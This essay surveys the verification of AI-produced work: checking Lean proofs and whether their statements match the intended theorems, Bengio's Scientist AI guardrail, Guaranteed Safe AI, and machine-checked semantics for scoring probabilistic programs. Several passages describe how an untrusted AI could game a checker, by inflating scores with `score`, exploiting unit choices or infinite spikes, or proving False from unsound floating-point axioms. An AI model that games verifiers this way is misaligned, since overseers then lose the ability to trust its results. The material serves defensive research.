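The trusted base still includes the processors, the compilers, the program that exports the proof, and the official kernel, which checked the proof about con-leche. The circularity is limited, because the official kernel had to be right only about that one proof, which anyone can also run through other checkers. After that, con-leche can check any number of other proofs.

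The proof about con-leche also assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, since Gödel proved that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. For Lean the assumption is well understood. Earlier work by Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, remains consistent after adding infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinities too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations.

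But two consistent systems can still prove different theorems. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proved that Lean's logic and the extended set theory prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A mathematician who trusts that set theory therefore has no extra reason to doubt Lean's logic on such statements.

Size is a more practical worry. Checking the Riemann proof with con-leche took about 50 gigabytes of memory. One Lean project has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura reports proposals for libraries of over a billion. He says the current way of running external checkers will not scale that far. The checkers would need a more compact export format and a way to recheck only what has changed.

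### Is it the right theorem?

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to promote Lean, proposes four questions to ask about an AI-written Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the formal statement, and whether the proof is valid. The Lean community went through all four questions for the Riemann hypothesis.

The first question needs someone who understands the mathematics. Machines can do most of the work on the last three questions, though this may take a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

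*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Buzzard, 2026) gives an example of a formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. If someone states this in Lean for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, the statement compiles and looks right, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

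This slip is harmless because a sound checker will not accept a proof of a false statement. A slip that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. For example, if the statement required *n* to be at least 3 and also less than 3, no number would qualify, and the "theorem" would have a trivial proof. Every kernel in the table would correctly accept that proof.

For a famous theorem, people can take the statement from a source they already trust. Mathlib has a short definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. It states that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2, excluding *s* = 1 and the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The community put this statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved the same statement. Nobody had to search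 the 17 million lines of that code for the theorem.

It is harder when Mathlib lacks the definitions. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. According to Buzzard, the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from an AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that fix what the theorem means, including those of the "sporadic" groups that belong to no general family. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these carefully. (The Hodge conjecture, which is still open, may be worse: one formal version needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state it.)

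Buzzard thinks Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly. If someone had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. I expect this check to miss definitions that are too loose, since extra groups on the list only make the theorem easier to prove.

Sometimes the code does not include the paper's main result. Also in October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its AI, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard has no reason to think that the remaining proofs would fail his tests, but when he wrote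 in mid-November, nobody had run the tests on many of them.

### Does a checked theorem mean a correct paper?

An AI-written result often comes as a paper in English together with a Lean proof. A valid Lean proof does not show that the English proof is correct, because the two may use different arguments. The first example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) uses school algebra. They gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The incorrect proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The model instead used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

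They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One lemma in the paper controls the first *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The corresponding Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, because its proof sums a different series. Elsewhere, a bound on the pressure has a different form in Lean and a substantially different proof. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code gives no assurance that the paper's arguments are right, though they do not say that the paper is wrong.

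The reasoning in an AI's Lean proof can be expected to differ sometimes from the reasoning in the paper it is based on. The AI drafts the proof with the paper as a guide and revises it until the checker accepts it, but no step compares the reasoning in the two. If the paper has a mistake, the AI has to depart from it to get a proof accepted.

Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, so OpenAI's result about Navier–Stokes stands. But the paper still needs referees, especially if other mathematicians want to use its lemmas or learn its methods.

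They also argue that no AI can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. A textbook might give an equation with an adjustable whole number *n* and define *N* as the smallest *n* for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It might then set *r* = 1/(*N* + 1) and state that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every *n*, neither *N* nor *r* exists. A faithful translator would have to detect this and refuse to translate the passage. But no program can decide whether *N* exists for every such equation, and neither could a machine able to tell whether any given program eventually stops, which is already more than an ordinary computer can do.

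Lean gives no warning either. For example, the equation *x* + *y* = *n* always has the solution *x* = *n*, *y* = 0. Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. If the translator uses that function to define *N*, then *r* is 1, the algebra works, and the code compiles, although the textbook's *r* does not exist.

The impossibility result covers every possible text, and people can't resolve every case either. It doesn't prevent an AI from translating a particular paper correctly, or an expert from confirming the translation. Most papers don't define numbers whose existence is an unsolvable problem.

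Ordinary mistakes are a more immediate problem. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Meta's paper said that the AI had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who went through that book and could not find a single formalised statement without a fatal error. All of that code had passed Lean. Meta's project had also checked whether the translations kept the meaning of the originals, but other AIs did most of that checking.

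## Why would an AI that weighs scientific theories need a checker?

Meta relied mostly on AIs to judge its translations because Lean's kernel cannot check their meaning. People would have the same problem on almost every question with an AI that weighed scientific theories. It would report how much more probable one theory is than another, and no kernel exists to accept or reject that number.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called the Scientist AI, as a safer alternative to AI agents, which may deceive people while pursuing goals. Researchers could use the Scientist AI as a tool, and it could also block an agent's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high.

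### Theories first, then answers

The 2025 design has two parts. The *world model* takes in data and produces theories, each made up of readable statements about what causes what. It weights each theory by its posterior probability. The prior falls exponentially with a theory's length in bits. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory ten bits longer than another must make the data 1,024 times as probable to reach the same posterior.

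The *inference machine* takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability of that answer. Ideally it averages the predictions of all the theories, weighted by their posteriors. Take the coin that landed heads three times. Theory A, the fair coin, has a posterior of 1/3 and gives heads on the next toss a probability of 1/2. Theory B, the coin with an unknown chance *p*, has a posterior of 2/3 and gives heads 4/5, since three heads in a row make high values of *p* more likely. The answer is

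1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 4/5 = 7/10

Bengio and colleagues want the AI to average the predictions of competing theories because it is safer. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but only one predicts that an action will do harm. An AI that settled on a single theory might pick the wrong one and miss the danger, whereas an average over both always includes the predicted harm.

Nobody can calculate this average exactly for real theories. It is easy to estimate how probable wet grass is after rain, but estimating how probable rain is when the grass is wet requires considering every other possible cause, including sprinklers. The inference machine would therefore be a neural network that approximates the average. The network may be enormous even when the theory is short, just as the rules of Go fit on one page of code but playing Go well takes a large network.

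### Separating facts from claims

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) specifies the design in much more detail. The main component is now a neural network called the Predictor, which estimates how probable one statement is given others. Its target is still a posterior over causal theories, and the specification treats each theory as a program. But the Predictor only has to estimate what those programs imply, not run them.

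The training data use two kinds of syntax. Most sources become *communication acts*, which record that somebody said something. One example is that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The record is true although the claim is false. *Factual syntax* is only for direct measurements, the results of executed computations, proven statements, and hypotheses whose truth the Predictor has to estimate. Someone who asks about the Earth's acceleration in factual syntax is asking about the Earth, not about what people say. (Bengio and colleagues list what the conversion into these two forms must achieve, but do not yet give an algorithm for it.)

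The distinction between communication acts and facts would give a checker an obvious place in the design. An AI's report of a theory's score is a communication act, but the score could go into the data as a fact once a trusted checker has confirmed it.

A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that may help answer a question. Whenever the evidence includes someone's claim, the proposals must include the statement that the claim is true. The Predictor then estimates how probable the proposed statements are, and the system averages over several sets of them. The user can read the statements alongside the answer.

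### Where the numbers come from

Suppose the question is whether a compound is toxic, and the only evidence is a laboratory's report that it is. The Explainer proposes the statement "the compound is toxic". The Predictor estimates a probability of 0.2 that the compound is toxic, leaving the report aside. It also estimates that the laboratory would report toxicity with probability 0.9 if the compound is toxic and 0.05 if it is not. Bayes' rule then gives

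(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.82

Anyone can read the hypothesis and redo the arithmetic, but the prior probability of the hypothesis and the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis both come from the network. If the network had supplied 0.5 instead of 0.05, the answer would have been 0.31, with the same hypothesis and equally valid arithmetic. The user cannot tell which figure is right or where the network got it.

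The 2026 specification describes the Predictor as a verifier of the Explainer's arguments. But the same network judges the argument and gives the answer, so the check is not independent. Training penalises contradictory probabilities, though Bengio and colleagues expect that the network will never be perfectly consistent in practice. Even perfect consistency would not be enough, because the figures with 0.5 are just as consistent as those with 0.05.

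The 2025 proposal has the same gap. Bengio and colleagues expected that for large problems the inference machine itself might have to estimate the likelihood of the data under each theory. If a theory takes a lot of computation to apply, they write, the network will approximate it badly and tend to underestimate its likelihood. For large molecules, the system would therefore come to give more weight to the approximations of chemistry than to the equations of quantum physics.

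They think this helps to explain why we have chemistry at all. The preference is sensible for making predictions with limited computing power, but it would be misleading as a verdict on the two theories. Quantum physics would score badly because the network could not do the calculation, not because the theory fits the data badly. A user who saw only the scores could not tell which was the reason.

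### Isn't an honest AI enough?

The main argument of the 2026 specification is that the Predictor has no incentive to mislead anyone, because training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose answers would lead to serious harm even with a guardrail in place. They argue that such harm would require a coordinated pattern of underestimates across many questions. They explicitly exclude errors caused by too little data or computing power.

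A separate result concerns accuracy. One version counts an answer as a failure if the Predictor gives a probability above 0.95 when the correct posterior is below 0.9. With enough training, such failures become vanishingly rare. But the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the correct posterior, and it covers the whole run of questions, so a user cannot tell from it whether a particular answer of 0.97 is one of the failures. A certificate for RSA-896 or for a theorem, by contrast, applies to a single answer.

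So a checker would be useful even if the argument for honesty is right. It would also address a worry that Bengio and colleagues leave open, that the network may have beliefs it cannot put into words and that never appear in the Explainer's statements. If a checker recalculated the score from a written theory, these beliefs could affect which theories the network proposed but not their scores.

### What others have asked to have checked

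*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting a formal check between a powerful AI and the world. The scheme needs three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that, if the world model is right, the AI meets the specification.

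Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. Level 1 is ad hoc testing. A level 6 method would cover every case if it ran forever, and a level 8 method also reports how much it has left uncovered when it stops. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or above. For formal proofs they consider level 9 sufficient, because people can rely on a checker of a few hundred lines without understanding the proof, which is the de Bruijn criterion. The claim that more computing brings the Scientist AI's answers closer to the truth is most like level 6.

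Their verifier takes the world model as given and doesn't check how the model got its probabilities, which is the opaque part of the Scientist AI. They suggest that language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, which people could read and audit. They expect the main difficulty to be making these programs predict accurately.

Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) proposes that powerful hardware should run only programs that come with a proof of safety. An AI may write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. The proposal extends Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code from packet filters to superhuman AI.

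One item in their list of research challenges comes very close to a checker for scientific theories. They ask for formal verification of probabilistic programs, including proofs "that learning and inference were correctly performed on specified data". They also want proofs that bad outcomes have probabilities below a stated limit. A proof can settle whether a calculation was done correctly, but a proof about the probability of bad outcomes is only as good as the program's description of the world.

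### Can anyone prove things about the real world?

That weakness is the main objection to both proposals. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal methods to check the design of its landing system's onboard computing for bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software.

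Living things are even harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine DNA synthesis machines that will not run without a proof of safety. Dickson replies that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would mean simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that this kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

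Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection. They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit. By their formula, a plan proved safe for *n* steps will actually be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, where the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step. With an ε of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is only about 37%. The proof doesn't supply ε, which has to come from evidence about the world.

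*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), by another of the paper's co-authors, replies that a model can be right without being exact. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which may be enough for a safety proof. Ammann suggests that you could rule out infection by a virus by checking that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. This test would also rule out some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body. Ammann concedes that the approach suits well-understood domains such as electrical grids, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do.

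In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro replies that the synthesis machine would only have to refuse sequences that are not on a list approved by a biosafety board. That is much easier to prove than that a design is "provably safe for humans", as the 2023 paper had asked, but it relies on the board to judge which sequences are safe.

I think Dickson is right about guarantees in the physical world, at least outside the well-understood domains that Ammann describes. Cautious models don't help much with scoring theories either. A theory that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees gives no probability for a reading of 30, so it has no likelihood to compare with a rival theory's. But scoring doesn't need a guarantee about the physical world.

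### Three claims about a theory

When someone presents a theory as a probabilistic program, together with some data and a score, they are making three claims:

1. The program defines a proper model, meaning one that is normalised.
2. The reported score is that model's score, meaning its marginal likelihood on the stated data.
3. The model describes the world.

The first two are mathematical claims about a program and a data file, which are systems of symbols, so Dickson's objection does not apply to them. The first claim matters because a program that is not normalised can outscore a normalised one whatever the data. The second matters because a wrong score distorts the comparison even when the model is fine. Reporting 1/2 instead of 1/4 for Theory B, for example, would raise its posterior from 2/3 to 4/5.

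A checker that confirmed both claims for two theories would provide most of what is needed to compare them. It could also confirm a prior based on length by counting bits, and the claims and priors together give the ratio of the two posteriors. This ratio is safer to certify than the posteriors themselves, which changed when Theory C was added to the comparison.

The third is a different kind of claim. Kang and Kim (2026) argue in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that learning from data cannot have a verifier in the way that proofs do. A machine can check that a probability follows from the recorded data and the stated assumptions, but no derivation from mathematics alone can establish whether the data and assumptions represent the world correctly. For example, the posteriors of the theories being compared will add up to one even if all of those theories are wrong.

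A program for the toxicity example would include 0.05 as the laboratory's false alarm rate. A checker could confirm that 0.82 follows from the program and the report. Someone would have to look at how often the laboratory has raised false alarms to find out whether 0.05 is right.

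## What does a probabilistic program mean, and how much of that has been machine-checked?

A checker can confirm that a program's score is 1/4 only if the program has one definite score. People often learn what a probabilistic program means by running it many times, but this gives an estimate that changes slightly each time they repeat the process. A checker needs a *formal semantics*, a rule that assigns each program one mathematical object. A claim about the program is then a claim about that object, which someone can prove or refute.

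### From runs to measures

Staton's *Probabilistic Programs as Measures* starts with someone who has forgotten what day it is and wants to work out whether it is the weekend. On average, ten buses an hour pass on weekdays and three an hour at weekends, and this person counts four in an hour.

```
weekend = sample(Bernoulli(2/7))
rate = 3 if weekend else 10
observe(Poisson(rate), 4)
return weekend
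```

`Poisson(rate)` gives the probability of each count when buses arrive independently at that average rate. Four buses have probability 0.168 at the weekend and 0.019 on a weekday. Multiplying by the priors of 2/7 and 5/7 leaves a weight of 0.048 on "weekend" and 0.014 on "weekday". The weights add up to 0.062, the marginal likelihood, and dividing by it gives the weekend a posterior of 0.78. (Staton's chapter prints the two posterior probabilities the wrong way round, which is the sort of slip a checker would catch.)

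The two weights before the division are the meaning of the program. Together they form an *unnormalised measure*. A measure gives every set of possible outputs a size, called its mass, and the masses of separate sets add up. The total mass of a probability distribution is 1, but the total mass of an unnormalised measure can be anything, and here it is the marginal likelihood. (The totals in the coin table were different. They ran over all possible data, whereas here the data are fixed and the total runs over the program's outputs.)

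When a program's output is continuous, each single value has zero mass. Staton compares this to throwing a dart, which always lands somewhere even though its chance of hitting any exact point is zero, so only regions can have positive probability. Suppose the program for Theory B, in which the coin has an unknown chance *p* of heads, returns *p*. After three heads, the values of *p* between *a* and *b* have mass (*b*⁴ − *a*⁴)/4. The range from 0.9 to 1 has mass 0.086 out of a total of 0.25, so its posterior probability is 0.34.

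The semantics builds such measures from a few rules. `sample` contributes the distribution it draws from. `observe` contributes a single point whose mass is the probability of the recorded value. `return` puts mass 1 on the value returned. To join two pieces of program, the semantics integrates the measure of the second over the measure of the first. Like the three rules for proof terms, these rules handle a program one part at a time. Many languages also have a `score` command, which multiplies a run's weight by any number the programmer chooses, making it easy to inflate a program's score.

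### Metres and centimetres

Suppose the person measures a 15-minute gap between two buses instead of counting buses. A gap of exactly 15 minutes has probability zero, so the program uses a *density*, the probability per hour near that value. Staton's densities are 1.42 for the weekend and 0.82 for a weekday, and the marginal likelihood is 0.991. A density can be greater than 1, and its value depends on the unit of time. Per minute, both densities are 60 times smaller and the marginal likelihood is 0.0165.

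The posterior for the weekend stays the same, because both densities shrink by the same factor. But if one theory gives its densities per hour and a rival gives them per minute, the first gains a factor of 60 from the choice of units alone. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026) rules this out by fixing one measure on the space of possible data in advance and defining every density with respect to it.

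The unit can also change the posterior within one program, as Jacobs (2021), in *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming*, shows with an example about a person's height:

```
h = sample(Normal(1.7, 0.5))
if sample(Bernoulli(0.5)):
    observe(Normal(h, 0.1), 2.0)
return h
```

Half of the runs use a measurement of 2.0 metres and half ignore it. Runs that ignore it keep a weight of 1, while those that use it have an average weight of 0.66, a density per metre. The estimated height is 1.81 metres. Rewriting the program in centimetres changes the 0.66 to 0.0066 but leaves the 1 unchanged, and the estimate becomes 170 centimetres. The estimates differ because the calculation adds a plain number to a quantity measured per metre. Jacobs got both answers by running the two versions in a language called Anglican.

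The formal semantics developed by Staton and others use the same arithmetic, so they give each version of the program a definite but different meaning. Jacobs does not consider this a fatal problem, since programmers can avoid writing such programs, and Stan, one of the most widely used probabilistic languages, does not allow this kind of random branching. That is less reassuring when an untrusted AI writes the programs.

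Jacobs would have the program observe a small interval around 2.0 and then take the limit as the interval's width goes to zero. In the limit, the runs that use the measurement have an infinitely small share of the weight, and the answer is 1.7 metres or 170 centimetres. A checker could also use the instrument's limited precision. If someone measured the height to the nearest centimetre, the recorded value has a probability of about 0.0066 in either unit. The program would still not be normalised, because the runs that ignore the measurement give every possible reading a weight of 1.

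Mixing probabilities with densities causes similar trouble. In another of Staton's examples, American grade averages run from 0 to 4 and Indian ones from 0 to 10. In each country, one student in a hundred gets exactly the maximum, and the rest are spread evenly over the range. A student with exactly 4 is certainly American, because an Indian student has zero probability of scoring exactly 4. A program that adds the probability of 1 for top American students to the densities of 0.25 and 0.1 for everyone else calculates only a 72% chance that the student is American.

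### A theory with an infinite score

Staton also describes a program whose marginal likelihood is infinite. The problem is to infer how long an astronomer's device ran before it broke down, which takes an hour on average. The device measures the distance between two stars, and its reading becomes more precise the longer it runs. When it breaks down, it reads exactly 1 light-year, which is the true distance.

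The prior density for a running time of *t* hours is *e*⁻ᵗ, and in the example the density of the reading given *t* is *e*ᵗ. Their product is 1 for every *t*, so the marginal likelihood is the integral of 1 from zero to infinity, which is infinite. No posterior exists, because it would have to be uniform over an infinite range. A simulation would not reveal this, since every run has a finite weight and the average over any finite number of runs is also finite.

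This program is normalised, meaning that for each running time the densities of all possible readings integrate to one. Only a reading of exactly 1 gets an infinite score, and a reading of 1.01 would score about 3.7. Staton proves that if a theory is normalised, data that give it an infinite score have probability zero under the theory. But that assumes someone wrote the theory before seeing the data. An AI that already knows the reading could put the infinite spike at exactly that value. Recording the data to a stated precision removes this problem too, because the score is then a probability and can't exceed 1. For a reading that rounds to 1.00, the probability is about 0.05.

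A score can also be zero, when the data are impossible under the theory, and no program can always tell when this is so. In Staton's example, a probabilistic program tosses a coin until it lands heads, taking *k* tosses, and then observes that a certain other program stops after exactly *k* steps. The score is positive if that other program ever stops and zero if it runs forever. Working out every score unaided would therefore require solving the halting problem, so a checker needs a certificate for the same reason that a proof checker needs a proof.

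### Kernels that are safe to combine

Most pieces of a program have no meaning on their own. `observe(Bernoulli(p), heads)` has a definite weight only once *p* has a value. Mathematicians describe such a piece with a *kernel*, a rule that takes the values of the earlier variables and returns a measure. (This kind of kernel is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.)

Staton uses *s-finite* kernels. A kernel is finite if a single upper limit on its total mass holds for all inputs, and s-finite if it is the sum of a possibly infinite sequence of finite kernels. The command `score(r)` is not finite, because *r* has no upper limit. But it can be split into one kernel that handles values of *r* from 0 up to 1, another for values from 1 up to 2, and so on. Each of these kernels is finite, so `score(r)` is s-finite.

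This generality is needed because reasonable programs can contain pieces with infinite total mass. *On S-Finite Measures and Kernels* (2018) notes that such pieces arise in importance sampling, a standard method that draws from one distribution and reweights the draws to imitate another. It also notes that the more familiar σ-finite kernels are not enough, because joining two of them can give a kernel that is not σ-finite.

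If every kernel were allowed, swapping two lines that don't depend on each other could change a program's result. For example, the "counting measure" on the real numbers gives mass 1 to every single number. Suppose a program draws *r* evenly between 0 and 1, draws *s* from the counting measure, and returns whether they are equal. For any given *r*, exactly one *s* matches, so "true" gets mass 1. If the program draws *s* first, a random *r* has no chance of matching it, so "true" gets mass 0. Staton proves that this cannot happen with s-finite kernels, and that the counting measure is not one of them. A checker can therefore let an untrusted party reorder independent lines to make an integral easier.

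### Theories with unknown functions

A theory may contain an unknown function, such as the curve relating a drug's dose to its effect, so the program draws a whole function at random. Standard probability theory has trouble with this because it begins by choosing which sets have a size, and no choice for the set of all functions on the real numbers makes it safe to apply a random function to a random number.

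*A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory* (Heunen, Kammar and colleagues, 2017) solves the problem by starting from random variables instead of sets. Its *quasi-Borel space* is a collection of values together with a collection of permitted functions that turn a real number, treated as a random seed, into one of those values. The permitted functions must satisfy three conditions, one of which is that they include every function that ignores the seed and always gives the same value. Functions between two quasi-Borel spaces form another quasi-Borel space, so a program can draw functions at random, pass them and apply them. On ordinary numbers, the new theory agrees with the old one.

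### What the proof assistants have accepted

Many of these definitions and theorems now exist in proof assistants. Affeldt, Cohen and Saito formalised s-finite kernels in Rocq (CPP 2023). Their language has no functions as values, and their library includes the theorem about exchanging integrals that justifies swapping independent lines. A follow-up, *Experimenting with an Intrinsically-Typed Probabilistic Programming Language in Coq*, adds a formal syntax for programs with sampling, scoring and normalisation, designed so that ill-typed programs can't be written. A checker needs a formal syntax because it has to work out from a program's text which measure the program defines.

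*Semantic Foundations of Higher-Order Probabilistic Programs in Isabelle/HOL* (Hirata, Minamide and Sato, 2023) covers programs that handle functions and condition on data. It combines quasi-Borel spaces with s-finite measures and includes a tool that automatically checks that a program is well typed. Users write programs directly as Isabelle expressions, which is convenient for proving theorems about them, but the work does not provide a way to compute a program's score.

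Lean's Mathlib has the mathematics but no probabilistic programming language. Degenne describes its treatment of Markov kernels, whose total mass is always 1, in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025). The library includes a disintegration theorem, which splits a joint distribution over parameters and data into a distribution over the data and a posterior for each possible data set. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (2025) adds a theorem that combines an infinite sequence of random steps into a single distribution, which helps with programs that have no fixed limit on running time.

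Quasi-Borel spaces are now available in Lean too. In *Formalizing Quasi-Borel Spaces in Lean 4*, Vandikas and Sotoudeh report more than 8,000 lines of code, covering function spaces, probability measures, lists and other common types. They have not finished the theory for programs with unrestricted recursion, and they omit Bayesian linear regression (fitting a straight line to data), a standard example that the Isabelle work includes.

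An AI-written library in Rocq does include it. Baudart, in *Quasi-Borel Spaces in Rocq*, credits Claude Opus 4.6 as a collaborator. The library proves that ordinary probability kernels fit into the quasi-Borel framework, and one chapter calculates the regression model's marginal likelihood, also called its evidence. The result is a machine-checked score for a model with continuous unknowns, although someone had to work out the proof for that particular model. *Library Before Proof* reports that the code has no unproved gaps and adds no axioms of its own. It argues that the bottleneck is now making such code readable for mathematicians, which matters here because people have to read the definitions before they can trust a score.

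Meta's AI-written Lean library, which Rammal, Patel and colleagues describe, also covers probability textbooks. McCarthy found errors in one of its books, so anyone building a checker on the probability definitions should read them first.

### Compilers that have to get the density right

Defining a language's semantics in a proof assistant does not make the software that people run correct. Bugs in this software are hard to notice because its output is random. *Verified Density Compilation for a Probabilistic Programming Language* (Tassarotti and Tristan, 2023) describes a bug in Stan versions 2.10 to 2.13 that slightly biased the results of almost every program and went unnoticed for more than six months.

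Eberl, Hölzl and Nipkow had already verified a compiler in Isabelle, described in *A Verified Compiler for Probability Density Functions* (2017). The compiler takes a program that generates random data, written in a small functional language, and produces a formula for the density of the data. For a theory with latent variables, this formula is the marginal likelihood. The compiler does not solve the integrals in the formula, so something else still has to calculate them. For a program like Theory B, it would give the integral of *p*³, not the number 1/4.

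Tassarotti and Tristan's compiler, ProbCompCert, handles part of Stan. Its semantics follows the structure of one that Gorinova and colleagues worked out on paper in *Probabilistic Programming with Densities in SlicStan* (2018), to their knowledge the first formal treatment of Stan. A Stan program computes the logarithm of a density, and a separate algorithm uses that density to draw samples from the posterior. Tassarotti and Tristan proved in Rocq that three compilation steps preserve the posterior. They did not verify the parser or the sampling algorithm. Their proof assumes that the normalising constant exists and is not zero, so it does not cover a program like the astronomer's.

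One of the three steps deliberately changes the marginal likelihood. The formula for the normal distribution includes the constant 1/√(2π), about 0.4. Such constants cancel out of the posterior, so the compiler may drop them to save time. Dropping this one makes the density about 2.5 times too large for one observation and about 9,800 times too large for ten. A rival theory that uses a different distribution would lose different constants, so comparing the two marginal likelihoods would be meaningless. Stan's official compiler also drops constants whenever a programmer uses the usual shorthand for observations. A compiler can therefore be correct in the sense that Tassarotti and Tristan proved and still be useless for comparing theories.

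The proof also exposed a false claim in Stan's reference manual, that dropping the constants never affects the samples. Dropping a constant can affect them if, for example, the number of times the program adds it depends on the unknown parameters. ProbCompCert checks for such cases, and Stan's developers confirmed the counterexamples.

### Samplers made from coin flips

*Formally Verified Samplers from Probabilistic Programs with Loops and Conditioning* (Bagnall, Stewart and Banerjee, 2022) goes further with a simpler language. Its compiler, Zar, turns a program into a sampler that uses only fair coin flips. One example program flips a biased coin until it lands tails and requires that the number of heads be prime. The paper proves in Rocq that if the fair coin flips are truly random, the samples follow the posterior exactly in the long run. Zar accepts only discrete programs that use rational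 probabilities and stop with probability 1. The proof doesn't bound how long the sampler takes or how many coin flips it needs.

Zar's semantics defines a program's score, its marginal likelihood, which samples do not directly provide. Even a program of a few lines can have an infinite sum as its score. With a two-in-three chance of heads, the prime-number program's score is (1/3)(2/3)ᵏ summed over all primes *k*, about 0.316.

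The SampCert project, described in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024), proved in Lean that particular samplers follow their stated distributions. Differential privacy protects individuals by adding random noise to published statistics, and a mistake in the noise can destroy the protection. SampCert's samplers generate this noise from whole-number versions of the normal and Laplace distributions, and one runs faster than an earlier unverified implementation. They would be useful in a larger system, but SampCert does not handle arbitrary theories or observed data.

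### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most of these proofs are about real numbers, but ordinary software uses *floating-point numbers*, which keep only about 16 significant digits in the standard format. A fair coin gives any particular sequence of 1,100 tosses a likelihood of 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰, which is too small for the format, so the computer rounds it to zero. Programmers avoid this by adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, but rounding errors remain. The order of addition can also change the result, as when 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes out slightly differently depending on which two numbers the computer adds first. The theorem that allows a checker to swap independent lines is therefore not exactly true of the software.

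ProbCompCert's proofs use axioms that treat floating-point numbers as real numbers and their arithmetic as exact. Tassarotti and Tristan say that these axioms "are not true", but they keep them in a separate module and think it unlikely that anyone would accidentally exploit a contradiction. The proof still rules out many compiler mistakes, but not rounding errors.

An untrusted AI might exploit the axioms deliberately. They assign a different floating-point number to every real number, which is impossible because there are infinitely many real numbers and only finitely many floating-point numbers. From that contradiction anyone can prove False, and then any score they like. A checker for untrusted theories should use exact fractions, as Zar does, or calculate upper and lower bounds that allow for rounding.

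### What a kernel could contain today

For discrete programs without loops, the kernel could be a short program that calculates exact scores. Zar's semantics already has the necessary rules. The kernel works backwards from the last line, starting with the number 1. An observation keeps that number where the data match and replaces it with 0 where they don't. A random choice averages the results of its branches. If Theory B allowed only the values 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 for *p*, each equally likely, the score for three heads would be

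(1/64 + 8/64 + 27/64) / 3 = 3/16

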